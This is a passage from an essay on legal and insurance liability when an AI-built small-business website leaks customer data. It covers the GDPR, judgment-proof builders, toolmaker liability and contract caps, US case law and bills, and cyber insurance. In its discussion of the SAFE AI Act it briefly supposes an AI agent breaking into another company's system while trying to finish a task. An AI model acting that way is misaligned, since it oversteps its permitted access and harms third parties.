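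That leaves the GDPR as the law most likely to apply to the salon. The owner decides why and how the site stores her customers' data, so she is responsible for protecting it. If a leak is likely to put people at risk, she has 72 hours after learning of it to tell the authorities. A hobbyist who runs a public forum has the same duties, because the GDPR's exemption for household use doesn't cover a site open to strangers.

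Customers can also claim compensation under the GDPR without having lost any money. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that losing control over one's data is harm in itself. The case concerned Facebook users' phone numbers, and the court suggested that about 100 euros could be appropriate. If 2,000 salon customers each received that amount, the total would be 200,000 euros. Few people go to court on their own for 100 euros, so the amount actually paid depends largely on whether a consumer group or law firm combines the claims.

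### Builders who cannot pay

Full liability in law may be far from full liability in practice. Steven Shavell calls this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): people cannot pay more than they own, so they ignore the part of a possible loss that exceeds it. If the salon is a limited company with 15,000 euros in assets, then 15,000 is the most it can lose. The check is worth

0.05 × 15,000 = 750 euros

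to the owner, who will not pay 2,000 for it even if she understands it perfectly. The company would need assets of more than 40,000 euros before liability changed her decision. Higher fines or damages would make no difference, because she could not pay those either.

The law can avoid this problem by holding the toolmaker liable, which would give the toolmaker an incentive to prevent flaws. If a toolmaker spent a million euros on an automatic check that worked as well as the professional one and protected 10,000 sites like the salon's, the check would cost 100 euros per site instead of 2,000. The toolmaker would also know more about each flaw, because it sees the same flaw many times, while each owner sees it once at most.

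Making toolmakers liable also has drawbacks. They would raise prices or refuse risky projects, and some useful sites would never be built. Site owners who expect the toolmaker to pay might stop thinking about which data they collect. A court could divide the loss by making the toolmaker pay for leaving out a standard protection and the owner pay for ignoring a plain question about who may see the data.

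### Toolmakers' terms and American proposals

Toolmakers' contracts currently put most of the loss on the user. According to Cornelißen, Lovable's documentation makes users responsible for ensuring that an application is secure enough for its purpose. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 limit a user's claim to the greater of $100 or the fees paid in the previous twelve months, so a salon owner on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240.

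These contracts bind only the user, because her customers never agreed to them. Customers could sue the toolmaker directly, and under the Product Liability Directive no contract can limit what an injured person may claim. Where the directive doesn't apply, they would usually have to show that the toolmaker owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when someone else decided what the site should do.

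American law makes it harder for victims of data leaks to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages in federal court for a mere risk of future harm. Someone whose phone number has leaked may therefore have to wait to sue until a criminal uses it, and by then it may be impossible to prove where the leak came from. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers for harm.

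A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The rule seems to fit an agent that breaks into another company's system while trying to finish a task. It fits the salon case less well, because the agent only wrote a site with a missing check, which a stranger then exploited. A court would have to decide whether writing that site counts as an action against the customers.

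If the law made the toolmaker liable, it would not need to hold the novice liable too, because the toolmaker would pay. Without such a rule, an American novice with few assets has little reason to fear claims from customers or to sue the toolmaker.

### Insurance

Insurance could correct the builder's incentives and supply some of the missing knowledge. Suppose the chance of the 200,000-euro leak is 8% without the check and 3% with it. An insurer that covers the whole loss would need to charge at least 16,000 euros without the check and 6,000 with it. An owner who had to have the policy would buy the 2,000-euro check to get the 10,000-euro discount, even if she knew nothing about access control.

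But an owner with 15,000 euros in assets would not buy such a policy voluntarily. Without insurance or the check, her own expected loss is 8% of 15,000, or 1,200 euros. The policy and the check together would cost her 8,000 euros, mostly to protect other people. A novice with few assets will therefore buy insurance only if it is required, for example by a landlord, a payment company or the law, or if the cover is so limited that it is cheap.

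The insurer also has to know what it is insuring. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Exclusions let insurers avoid pricing a risk they have little data on, but also remove the discount that would have rewarded a careful user. For the salon, a separate cyber policy matters more, because general liability policies often excluded data leaks already.

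Cyber insurers commonly require security measures such as backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). People who do not understand these conditions can lose their cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. A salon owner who ticks a box about "access controls" because her site has a login could lose her cover in the same way.

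Insurers can rely less on such answers if they test the site themselves. Some already scan applicants' systems from the internet. Palmer's script found 170 exposed sites by visiting only their homepages, so an insurer could run something similar before quoting a price and tell the owner what to fix. This scan would still miss flaws that appear only after login.

A toolmaker could also buy one policy for all the sites it hosts and include the cost in the subscription. The novice would then be insured without applying, and her customers could be compensated even if she had no money. The insurer would charge the toolmaker more for every flaw that kept recurring, which would give the toolmaker a reason to fix it.
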